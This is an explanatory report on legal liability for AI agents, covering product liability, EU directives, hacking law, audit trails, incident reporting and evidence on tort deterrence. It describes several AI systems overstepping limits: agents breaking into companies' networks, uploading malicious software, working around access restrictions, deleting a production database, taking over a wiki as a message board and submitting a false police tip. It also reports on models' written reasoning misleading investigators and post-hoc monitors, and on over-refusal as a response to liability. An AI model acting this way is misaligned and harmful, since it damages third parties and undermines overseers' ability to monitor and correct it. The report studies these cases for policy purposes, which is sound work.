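OpenAI's statistics will make that defense harder in some of these cases. The company has estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Hilbert multiplies this by 900 million weekly users to get 630,000 people. OpenAI knew that large numbers of vulnerable people were using its product, though it couldn't have known which of them would come to harm. But the figure doesn't measure how many of them were ill before they opened the app, or how many got worse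 because of it, so causation may be a harder problem than foreseeability in these cases.

Product liability fits the July attack less well, because OpenAI was using the models internally and hadn't sold anything to Hugging Face. Ramakrishnan lists internal deployment and the release of open models among the situations that product liability covers poorly. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would create a federal product liability claim for harm caused by AI, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. A federal claim would remove doubts about whether software is a product, but it would not automatically cover a system that its developer never put on sale.

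### The EU's two directives

The EU has gone further. Its new Product Liability Directive imposes strict liability for defective software, including AI systems, that companies put on the market from December 9, 2026. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider its ability to keep learning after release.

The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose evidence when ordered to, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a victim may need to show only that a defect was likely.

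Foreseeability matters again when manufacturers defend themselves, because they can usually avoid liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge wasn't advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. Proving that is much harder than showing that their own staff didn't know about it. The relevant period also includes any time the product remains under the manufacturer's control, so a developer that runs a model on its own servers can't rely only on what people knew on the day of release. National governments may limit or remove the defense, so it will vary by country.

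The directive's main weakness for cases involving AI agents is that it doesn't cover companies' losses, whether or not anyone could have predicted them. Only individuals can claim, and the directive excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. If the same accidents had happened in Europe, neither PocketOS nor Hugging Face could have recovered its losses under it.

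The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 for claims based on fault, might have helped businesses harmed by AI agents. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases could have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. These businesses must therefore rely on contracts and on national fault rules, which differ from country to country.

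### Treating the AI like an employee

Employers are liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful and did not expect them. At the hearing, Ohm compared AI agents to employees, saying that reports on the July attack would read "like a criminal indictment" if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

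A rule like this would prevent companies from blaming their software. Air Canada tried to do that after its chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a refund, arguing in effect that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay. But the tribunal did not need to treat the chatbot as an employee, because it found that Air Canada itself had failed to take reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate.

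An employer is normally liable only if the employee did something wrong. When a driver crashes, a court can ask how a reasonable driver would have behaved. It is less clear whether a court should compare an AI agent with a reasonable person, an average agent or the best one available. An agent might be much safer than a person overall and still make an error that no person would make, such as deleting a database to fix a login problem. Ramakrishnan calls this the baseline problem. It matters less when the conduct would be an obvious crime if a person did it, as in July.

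The comparison also doesn't settle which company is the employer. Hilbert thinks agency law deals well with the business that deploys an AI system but may not reach the developer that trained it. He cites Mobley v. Workday as a case in which a court held a company liable under agency law, but the 2024 ruling only let the claim proceed. Workday sells software for screening job candidates, and the plaintiff, a job applicant, argued that it was acting as an agent of the employers that used its software. The alleged agent was therefore a company with its own money and lawyers, which makes the case easier than one in which the agent is software.

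### The malfunction doctrine

In an ordinary negligence case, a victim who can't identify anything the defendant did wrong loses before the case reaches a jury. Courts make an exception for some accidents that seldom happen without carelessness. In Escola v. Coca-Cola (1944), a bottle exploded in a waitress's hand, and the California Supreme Court let the jury infer that the bottler had been negligent. Product liability has a similar rule that lets a jury infer a defect from how a product failed.

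Ramakrishnan wants courts to bring such a malfunction doctrine into negligence law for AI models. It would apply when a model does something that closely resembles an intentional wrong or a crime, or clearly fails to perform as safely as people may legitimately expect. The victim could then take the case to a jury without further proof of carelessness. Hugging Face, for example, would mainly have to prove, perhaps from logs, that OpenAI's agents broke in, and could leave OpenAI to explain what precautions it took.

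The objection is that an AI model can malfunction even if its developer was careful. Suppose one developer in five is careless, and a careless developer's agents are r times as likely to break into a network as a careful developer's. The share of break-ins that involve a careless developer is then 0.2r/(0.2r + 0.8).

| How much likelier a break-in is at a careless developer | Share of break-ins involving a careless developer |
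|---|---|
| Twice as likely | 33% |
| Four times | 50% |
| Ten times | 71% |

With these numbers, a break-in is good evidence of carelessness only if care greatly reduces the chance of one. Care may have that effect on escapes from a test environment, because engineers know how to isolate a network. It is less likely to have that effect on strange answers in long conversations, which even the most careful developers don't know how to rule out.

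A better argument for the doctrine is that the developer has the records. OpenAI can show what precautions it took far more easily than Hugging Face can show what OpenAI neglected. The doctrine doesn't oblige a jury to find for the victim, but many companies would rather settle than explain to a jury why their software committed what looks like a crime, so the results could be fairly close to strict liability. That would be acceptable for break-ins, because the victims did nothing to invite them. But applying the doctrine to every disappointing output would raise costs across the whole industry.

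### Different rules for different settings

Abraham and Sharkey argue in *Untangling AI Liability* that scholars have exaggerated the problem of AI's opacity. Several existing rules depend on outcomes or on what a reasonable company would have done, so a court can apply them without knowing what happened inside a model. A defamatory statement, for example, is defamatory whatever process produced it. Abraham and Sharkey see a greater challenge in deciding whether all AI should fall under one liability rule or several. Tort law has moved toward uniform standards for centuries, but they argue that different uses of AI and kinds of harm need different rules, whether negligence, product liability, strict liability or special legislation.

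Matching the liability rule to the activity is persuasive, because each rule fails in different cases. Negligence suits a doctor who relies on a diagnostic tool, since the doctor can still decide how to use it. Product liability suits a companion app sold to teenagers. Strict liability suits a company that runs hacking tests near other people's networks. However, this approach would lead to more argument about which rule applies. The same general-purpose model can power all three uses, so courts would have to classify the activity rather than the technology, and companies would describe their activities in ways that brought them under the mildest rule.

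### Hacking law and the bills in Congress

Criminal law depends even more on the defendant's state of mind. The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorization. Even its offense of recklessly causing damage requires intentional access. Justice Department policy, as quoted by Johnson, requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant "was aware of the facts" that made the access unauthorized. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the department's cybersecurity unit, said he would not pursue a charge for such attacks under the current statute.

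Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who advises on AI, told Johnson that companies could claim ignorance only the first time. In his view, a company that lets it happen again after several incidents is at least acting knowingly. His argument works well for negligence, because each published incident makes the next more foreseeable, but it is less convincing for knowledge in criminal law. A builder of skyscrapers may be almost sure that some worker will eventually die, but courts don't ordinarily treat the builder as having knowingly killed someone. Similarly, if agents escape in one test out of 1,000, a company that runs 10,000 tests has a more than 99.99% chance of at least one escape (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). Running those tests without fixing the problem looks more like recklessness than knowledge.

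The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced on October 1, would amend the hacking statute to deal with this. The Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) describes its terms. Reckless operators would face criminal and civil liability for hacking damage. Developers would face both if they lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack. Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases, and Murphy said that executives might go to prison.

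For developers, the bill requires only that they could have foreseen a model's ability to hack, not the particular attack. Leading developers test for that ability and publish the results, so they could rarely deny knowing about it. The dispute would then be about whether their safeguards were reasonable, which is the usual question in a negligence case. This standard is sensible for awarding damages but harsh for imposing prison sentences, because serious crimes usually require at least a conscious disregard of the danger, and "should have known" would cover an executive who was merely careless.

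Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would clarify developers' civil liability when their agents cause harm and make it easier for third parties to sue them, Wu (2026) reported on October 7 in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Third parties need this help most, because a company like Hugging Face has no contract with the developer whose agents attacked it.

Regulators may not have to wait for either bill. Ohm told the senators that the Federal Trade Commission could use its power over unfair and deceptive practices, and that state tort law could adapt. The commission doesn't have to prove intent to show that a practice is unfair, but it generally can't fine a company for a first violation. California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the July attack may show sooner how far existing state law reaches. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027,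 will have to be reintroduced.

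## Whether harms can be detected, traced and reported

A company pays for harm only if somebody notices it, traces it to the company's AI system and reports it to a victim, court or regulator who can act. If each of these steps succeeds 80% of the time, the company pays for about 51% of the harm it does (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The company described earlier would buy a $150,000 safeguard only if it expected to pay for more than half of its accidents, so 51% is just enough. If each step succeeds 70% of the time, the company pays for about 34% of the harm and would not buy the safeguard.

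### The false tip in Philadelphia

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic was testing Claude Haiku 4.5 by having it invent and perform tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page about an unsolved murder had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. The model filled in the form, writing that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026). The site gave no description of the killer. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited submitting forms.

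The notification email went to spam, and neither the police nor Anthropic knew about the tip until Anthropic found it in its own test logs on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on October 7, and that they then found the tip in their records. The police called the 81-day delay "unacceptable". Anthropic did not know about the tip for the first 72 of those days.

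Nobody was hurt, but a false tip could have sent detectives after an innocent person. The tip was also very hard to trace from outside, because the police had no sign that an AI model had written it. Anthropic had a log of the model writing the tip but had not looked at it.

Anthropic disclosed the tip on October 9 along with several other cases. In these, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact as minimal. It doesn't name the organizations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those reasons are sensible, but without the names, outsiders can't check how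 small the impact was.

A company can sometimes find harm quickly once it decides to look. After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face on July 21, Anthropic began searching its own tests on July 23. By the next day, it had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems, the earliest in April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the two organizations it had reached had not noticed the break-ins. If Anthropic and Irregular, the partner that ran the test environment, had reviewed their logs more thoroughly, they might have found the incidents without being prompted by OpenAI's disclosure.

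A quick search can also miss incidents, as Anthropic's missed the January break-in. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million for closer review. A person spending five minutes on each would need about 380 working years, so Anthropic had Claude read them. The search found no other break-ins as serious as the first four. Anthropic published the result on September 9, almost three weeks before it found the Philadelphia tip. The search may not have covered that test, or searching for break-ins may be a poor way to find a false statement on a web form.

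### What an audit trail must hold

An audit trail has to let someone who wasn't there reconstruct what the agent did, what information it had and what people had allowed it to do.

| What to record | What it helps to establish | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings, such as temperature | Which system acted, and whether anyone can run it again | Developer and deployer |
| Full prompt, including the deployer's hidden instructions | What people asked for and what they forbade | Deployer and user |
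| Every tool call, with its exact contents and time | What the agent did | Deployer |
| Permissions and credentials at that moment | What the agent could have done, and who allowed it | Deployer, user and outside services |
| Responses from outside systems | What information the agent had when it acted | Deployer and outside services |
| Human approvals | Whether a person had a chance to stop it | Deployer and user |

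In the PocketOS case, a log of tool calls alone would show little more than a command to delete a storage volume. The earlier responses would show a credential error, and the permissions would show that a token meant for one limited job could delete live data. The log has to record permissions as they were at the time, because administrators tend to change them straight after an accident. It also needs the text of any web page or file the agent read, since an attacker may have hidden instructions there.

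The agent must not be able to edit the log, and ideally the company shouldn't be able to rewrite it unnoticed either. One common method gives each entry a fingerprint computed from its contents and the previous fingerprint, hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁), where H is a function that turns any text into a short code. Changing an old entry changes its fingerprint and every later one. If the company gives its latest fingerprint to an outsider each night, anyone can later detect a change to the entries it covers. The method can't reveal an event that the company never recorded.

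American stock markets already keep a shared record of every order, so detailed logging on a large scale is feasible. But agents' logs are more intrusive because they may include medical questions, passwords and private letters. In May 2025, a judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations even if users had deleted them, and the order stayed in force until September. A company could reduce the privacy risk by encrypting full logs and opening them only after an incident. It should probably keep records of commands and permissions longer than the text of conversations, which is more private.

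### Why a replay may come out differently

Even with a complete log, an investigator often can't reproduce an agent's failure by running it again. Small differences in hardware can change an output even at a temperature of zero, and the developer may have retired that version of the model. The outside world will have changed too. For example, the database in the PocketOS deletion no longer exists in the same state. An investigator can feed the agent the recorded responses instead, but once the agent issues a different command, the log won't contain a response to it.

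If an agent fails once in 1,000 attempts at a task, an investigator who replays the task 100 times has only about a 10% chance of seeing the failure (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰), and would need about 3,000 replays for a 95% chance. A company that reruns the task 20 times without a failure has therefore shown very little. A single test can miss even frequent misconduct. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of AISI's 43 runs, so a tester who ran it once would have had about a four in five chance of seeing none.

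Repeated replays are more useful for estimating how likely a failure was, which a court needs to know when it weighs a precaution against the risk. They can also show that a single run made a model look better than it was. In one of the July incidents, an internal Anthropic model stopped its attack after identifying the target as real, and Anthropic first presented this as an encouraging sign. When Anthropic later reran the model from points in the same transcript, the model usually continued the attack, so its decision to stop may have been luck.

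### What a model's written reasoning is worth

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. Investigators naturally read this reasoning first, but experiments show that it can leave out what determined the answer. Turpin, Michael and colleagues, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), gave models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, and they justified the choice with plausible arguments that almost never mentioned the pattern.

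In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length. They added a hint about the answer to a question. When the hint changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better or worse.

A model's written reasoning can be misleading about why it acted. On July 30, Anthropic said that Claude had attacked real companies because it believed they were part of a simulation, as the model had repeatedly written in its reasoning. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation, admitting that it had relied too heavily on the model's statements. Its researchers had edited the transcript of the worst incident, in which Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code library, to make it clearer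 that the internet was real. With these edits, the model acknowledged the possibility of harm more often but usually attacked anyway, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic tested new monitors that check transcripts afterwards for sabotage and recklessness. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behavior. A company that wants to detect harm should therefore pay most attention to what an agent does, and treat its reasoning as something to investigate further.

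Victims and courts often don't need to know the agent's reasons, but engineers who want to correct the model do. Their best evidence comes from experiments like Anthropic's, in which researchers change one thing in a transcript and check whether the model's behavior changes. These experiments require access to the original model, which usually only the developer has.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and developers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. For standalone systems, these duties start in December 2027. The logs must serve purposes such as spotting risks and monitoring the system, but the Act specifies minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Six months may also be too short. Anthropic did not find the January break-in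 until August, and a company that kept logs for only six months could have deleted the evidence by then.

Separate rules cover reporting, and each has its own definition of a reportable incident.

| Law | What a developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or breach of fundamental rights | 15 days after learning of it, or 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure |
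| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets limits of 2 to 15 days |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026 | "Critical safety incidents" involving frontier models | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027 | Similar incidents | 72 hours |

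California's definition is narrow. It covers injuries or deaths after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights or a developer loses control of a model. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. It also applies when a model deceives its developer, outside a test designed to elicit deception, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The Philadelphia tip fits none of these, and even the attack on Hugging Face might not qualify. These laws are designed to warn governments about disasters. Replacing prior rules with liability would require reports of much more ordinary harm, because most lawsuits would be about that kind of harm.

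Their deadlines also start when a developer learns of an incident. If the Philadelphia tip had counted, Anthropic's nine days would have met California's limit and missed New York's, but neither deadline would have applied to the first 72 days. Such a deadline can even give a company a small reason not to look for incidents, since it starts only when the company finds one.

*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) says the White House's Super Intelligence Force demanded immediate disclosure on October 9 in response to Anthropic's report. The force added that it would not tolerate delayed notification, Eastland reported. This demand goes well beyond the state laws because it isn't limited to catastrophes. But a company can't be confident it is complying unless it knows what counts as an incident, and Anthropic's agents presumably do thousands of slightly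 wrong things every day. Anthropic was also rebuked after searching its own logs and publishing what it found. A rival that had never looked received no such rebuke, and its lawyers may have concluded that it is safer not to look.

### The incentive not to investigate

Ramakrishnan thinks liability itself gives developers a reason not to study their models' dangers. A developer that does so can cite the work as proof of care, but the work may also help someone who sues to show that the model caused the harm. It may also show that the company knew of the danger, which can lead to punitive damages on top of compensation. Makers of drugs, cars and chemicals have the same incentive, but regulators can require them to test and report. AI developers in the United States face much weaker duties.

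Strict liability wouldn't solve this. Because the victim would no longer have to prove carelessness, proof that the model caused the harm would matter even more, and the company would have more reason to avoid creating it. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights. If criminals use the model through the developer's servers, it may be identifiable from the logs, but if they download the weights, victims may never learn which model was used. The developer can therefore reduce its liability by choosing the more dangerous form of release. Under a negligence rule, a court might at least treat that choice as careless.

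Whether a company gains by disclosing an accident depends on the penalty for concealment and the chance of exposure. Suppose the company would owe damages H if it disclosed the incident, the truth would come out anyway with probability q, and concealment would add a penalty F. Silence costs q(H + F) on average and disclosure costs H, so the company gains by disclosing only if F is greater than H(1 − q)/q. For $1 million of harm and a 10% chance of exposure, the penalty has to exceed $9 million. If letting employees safely report the company raises that chance to 50%, a penalty just over $1 million is enough. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so for a large loss, the fine would make disclosure less expensive than silence only if the chance of exposure were high.

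The record so far is a little better than this suggests. Anthropic looked for incidents that the victims had not noticed and then told them, although it could have faced lawsuits. Companies care about their reputations, and some of their employees care about safety. But nobody can count the incidents that developers found and didn't disclose, so a few voluntary disclosures don't show that disclosure is normal. Some misconduct comes out only because it leaves public traces. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed in September that agents had taken over a little-known German wiki and used it as a message board.

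One advantage of liability is that lawsuits can uncover evidence. Ramakrishnan cites research finding that private lawyers' investigations have helped start car recalls. The complaint in the Raine case alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week to release a model ahead of Google. But a plaintiff's lawyer can only demand documents that exist, and only from a company the victim has already identified.

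A law requiring investigation deals with the problem more directly, because a company can't skip a required test to avoid learning the result. Ramakrishnan's suggestion of extra damages for failing to investigate is weaker, since it applies only after somebody has won a lawsuit, and a victim who never learns what happened won't sue. An agency that could fine a company for not searching its logs would not have to wait for a victim to come forward. Even so, a company that doesn't want to find problems can usually design the required search to miss most of them.

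Courts can punish companies that destroy evidence, but within limits. In US federal court, a company must preserve electronic records once it should expect a lawsuit. If it then loses them through carelessness, the judge can try to offset the disadvantage to the other side. The judge can only tell the jury to assume the records were damaging if the company meant to keep them from its opponent. These rules don't apply to a company that never kept logs, or that deleted them on a routine schedule before anyone complained. The better rule would require companies to keep certain logs from the start and let courts presume the missing facts against a company that doesn't have them. The EU's new product liability rules include a similar presumption for when a company withholds evidence.

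### Aviation's confidential reports

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing 92 people. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

Since 1976, the United States has had a system for passing on such warnings. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send confidential reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names and publishes what others can learn from. In return, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) will not fine a pilot or suspend their license for an accidental violation if they report it within ten days and have not had another in the previous five years. This protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate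 violations or stop a victim from suing, and the FAA can still record the violation.

The system has received about two million reports and now gets more than 100,000 a year, so the offer does persuade people to talk. Denmark saw a similar result after it passed a law in 2001 to protect people who reported mistakes. Its air traffic controllers filed more than 900 reports in the law's first year, up from about 15 the year before. The number of crashes the reports prevented is harder to establish, because better engines, navigation and training also helped make flying much safer over the same decades. NASA warns that its data can't show how common a problem is, because reporting is voluntary.

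Reporting a problem does not ensure that anyone acts on it. In November 2018, between the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, a captain filed a report with the US Aviation Safety Reporting System calling the aircraft's manual "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient". The aircraft stayed in service until after the second crash.

A similar system for AI would suit cases like the Philadelphia tip, in which little harm occurred but other developers could learn from the mistake. Those developers might have checked whether their own test instructions also lacked a rule against submitting forms. A neutral body could receive the report, remove the company's name and circulate the lesson within days. A regulator would agree not to fine the company if it reported promptly. This protection would not cover serious harm, just as aviation's does not cover accidents.

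A promise not to suspend a pilot's license is valuable to the pilot, but an AI engineer has no license and is more likely to fear dismissal or a lawsuit for breaking a confidentiality agreement. SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers, chiefly those whose job is to manage the most serious risks. An engineer who came across a false police tip would need broader protection.

Aviation also offers a partial answer to Ramakrishnan. After a crash, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates, and federal law bars victims from using its final report in a suit for damages. They can still use the underlying facts, such as the flight recordings. An AI law could likewise keep a developer's report to a safety body out of court while leaving the logs available to victims. That would reduce the legal risk of an honest analysis without hiding what the agent did. It would weaken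 the incentive to stay quiet but not remove it, because a developer would still worry that victims might learn from its report where to look.

### When several companies hold the evidence

Even honest companies with good logs may each have too little information to explain an accident. In the PocketOS case, Anthropic had the model, Cursor had the software that turned the model's outputs into actions, Railway had the records of its cloud service, and PocketOS knew what the agent was supposed to be doing. The car rental businesses that lost their bookings had none of this. Reed and colleagues call people in this position "recipients", meaning people who experience an AI system's actions but had no part in producing them.

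When evidence is split between companies, each can blame gaps in another's records. The split can also lead to honest mistakes. Anthropic attributes the accidental internet access behind the July incidents to a misunderstanding with Irregular. Either company's logs could have exposed the error, but neither company noticed it until Anthropic's review in July.

Reed and colleagues would divide responsibility according to what each company contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented, but keep the regulated business that uses the AI primarily responsible. This is fair in principle, but an outsider can't apply it without seeing everyone's records. It would be simpler to separate the duty to keep records from the duty to compensate the victim. Whoever holds a record would have to keep it and produce it after an incident, whether or not they were at fault. The victim could then sue either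 the company they dealt with or the one whose agent caused the harm, and the companies would divide the compensation between them.

Records held by different companies also have to be linked. Each task an agent performs could carry a reference number that appears in the developer's log, the deployer's log and every request to an outside service, along with a contact address. Railway could then match a deletion command to the run that produced it. If the Philadelphia police had noticed a strange tip, they could have called Anthropic in July. A criminal would remove the number, and open-weight models would often run without one, so this would mainly help to trace accidents by companies willing to identify themselves. It would also cost little, and a regulator could require it without predicting what an agent will do.

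## Whether liability makes people more careful

Good records and prompt reports make it more likely that a company will pay for harm. They prevent harm only if the prospect of paying makes people more careful, as the economic model of liability assumes. Researchers have tested that assumption on drivers, doctors, pilots and manufacturers for more than 40 years. Van Rooij and Brownlee (2021) examined existing reviews of this research in *Does Tort Deter?* and found the evidence inconclusive.

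The effect of liability is hard to measure, mainly because researchers can't assign liability to people at random. Instead, they compare people affected by a change in the law with people who weren't. If road deaths fall by 4% in states that changed their law and by 10% in states that didn't, the estimated effect of the change is a rise of about six percentage points. This method works only if deaths would have followed the same trend in both groups without the change in the law.

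### No-fault car insurance and road deaths

In 1971 Massachusetts became the first American state to adopt no-fault car insurance, and by 1975 16 states had it. Under no-fault, your own insurer pays for your injuries whoever caused the crash. You can sue the other driver only if your injuries or costs pass a threshold, so careless drivers have less to fear from lawsuits.

Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, studied all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998. Most no-fault states made insurance compulsory at the same time, and being insured can itself affect how people drive, so they compared no-fault states with states that required insurance but still allowed ordinary lawsuits. They also controlled for lasting differences between states, national trends, and factors such as income and unemployment.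 They estimated that no-fault raised road deaths by about 6%, which they equate to between 2,400 and 3,200 deaths a year nationwide. The effect was stronger in states with higher thresholds for suing, as one would expect if limits on lawsuits caused the increase.

The main weakness is that the result depends on the period studied. When Cohen and Dehejia looked only at the four-year window around each change in the law, the estimate was smaller and no longer statistically significant. That may be because they had much less data, but a longer period also gives unrelated changes more time to affect some states and not others.

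Earlier studies had produced conflicting results. Elisabeth Landes reported in 1982 that no-fault increased road deaths, but Paul Zador and Adrian Lund repeated her analysis in 1986 with data covering a longer period and found the opposite. Two other studies found no significant effect. Cummins, Phillips and Weiss, in *The Incentive Effects of No Fault Automobile Insurance*, found higher rates of fatal accidents under no-fault between 1982 and 1994. The law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom, writing for Jotwell, a website where legal scholars review new work, adds that some researchers found marked increases in Quebec and New Zealand, which adopted pure no-fault systems, but she still calls the evidence mixed.

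A 6% effect is hard to detect. An average state had around 1,000 road deaths a year. Chance alone would typically move that number by about 32 (the square root of 1,000), or 3%, and weather, fuel prices and recessions can move it further. The estimate therefore depends a good deal on which states, years and controls a researcher chooses.

### Hospitals and the right to sue

Five states (Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas) capped damages for pain and suffering in medical malpractice cases between 2003 and 2005. Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, found more preventable injuries in hospitals after such caps. In an earlier version, which Engstrom reviewed, they compared the five states with 26 that adopted no cap in those years and estimated the increase at 10% to 15%. Injuries rose gradually, and deaths did not rise noticeably. Zabinski and Black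 counted injuries from hospital billing records, which miss many of them, and they acknowledged that some other change in the five states might explain the increase.

Engstrom found the result surprising because malpractice law punishes carelessness so rarely. Only about 2% of patients injured by negligence sue, and one in six valid claims brings no payment, so fewer than 1.7% of these injuries lead to payment. Courts would have to multiply damages by about 60 to follow the rule of dividing them by the chance of payment. Even when a claim succeeds, an insurer usually pays, and a doctor's premium seldom depends on that doctor's past claims. If the caps did make hospitals less careful, it may be because people dread lawsuits for the stress, lost time and damage to their reputation as well as the money.

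Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does medical malpractice law improve health care quality*, however, used a national survey of hospital discharges and found no evidence that care got worse after states capped damages. They did find signs that it improved when states began to hold doctors to a higher legal standard. If they are right, the standard courts apply may matter more than the damages they award. That would be a problem for AI, where nobody yet knows what standard courts will apply.

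*How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) reviews more than 100 pieces of evidence and concludes that caps on damages do not generally harm patients. The Kentucky Hospital Association paid for the review, and hospitals benefit from caps, although the views are the researchers' own. The researchers themselves raise a more important reservation. When a study finds no significant effect, it is often hard to tell whether there is no effect or the study was too imprecise to detect one.

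Damage caps only reduce liability. The US military health system comes closer to removing it, because active-duty patients can't sue over care from military doctors on a base. Their families can sue wherever they receive care, and so can anyone the system sends to a civilian hospital. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, estimated the effect of the right to sue from these differences and from base hospital closures that moved soldiers into civilian care. Their records covered nearly 12 million people from 2003 to 2013, according to NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018). Patients who couldn't sue received about 5% less inpatient care and 22% less diagnostic testing, and their outcomes were no worse on the measures used.

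Frakes and Gruber call their evidence suggestive. Military doctors are more likely to be salaried, so they may gain less from ordering tests, and soldiers are healthier than most patients. The outcomes included deaths and readmissions, which might not reveal the sort of smaller mistakes that Zabinski and Black counted. Both studies may therefore be right.

Doctors seem to respond to lawsuits, but not always in ways that help patients. An extra scan can protect a doctor in court even if it provides no useful information. An AI developer worried about negligence claims might make its chatbot refuse to answer harmless medical questions, or add warnings that nobody reads. Strict liability should produce less of this, because a company that has to pay for the harm it causes, however careful it was, gains nothing from precautions that don't reduce harm.

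### Small aircraft after 1994

By the early 1990s, lawsuits had badly damaged American makers of small planes. A maker could be sued over any plane it had ever built, and thousands from the 1930s and 1940s were still flying. In 1994 Congress barred suits against manufacturers over planes with fewer than 20 seats that were more than 18 years old.

In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), Helland and Tabarrok used the law to study the owners and pilots of these planes. A manufacturer couldn't redesign a plane it had sold 18 years earlier, so any change in safety had to come from owners and pilots, who could no longer expect compensation from the manufacturer. In the 2008 working paper, they sampled 20,000 aircraft from records covering 1982 to 2003 and found that a plane's chance of an accident in a given year fell by about 11% once its manufacturer was no longer liable. The published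 estimate is about 13.6%, according to Tabarrok's 2013 Marginal Revolution post, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard*. Owners retired old planes sooner and flew less at night, and pilots more often wore seat belts and filed flight plans.

In the working paper, Helland and Tabarrok checked their result by pretending that the law had passed in 1987, and the apparent benefit disappeared. When they compared only planes aged 17 and 19, accidents fell by about 15%, but that could have been chance. The main weakness is that they measured accidents per plane, not per hour flown, and had only coarse data on hours. Some of the improvement therefore came from people flying less, which is safer but means they got less benefit from owning a plane.

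This study fits deterrence theory quite well, even though accidents fell when manufacturers' liability did, because pilots took more care once they bore more of the loss. The study doesn't show whether liability had made manufacturers design safer planes.

The same problem could arise with AI agents. If the vendor of a coding agent always paid in full for data the agent deleted, its customers would have less reason to keep backups the agent can't reach. Courts can limit this by reducing damages when the victim was careless. The problem is smaller for an outsider like Hugging Face, which did not choose to use OpenAI's agents and had little control over them.

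Liability can also make people less safe by raising prices. *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) reports that liability expenses for small aircraft rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986 and that sales of new planes fell by 90%. Pilots kept flying old planes, and the paper estimates that the aging fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Fuel prices and recessions also affected sales in those years, so liability may not have caused the whole decline.

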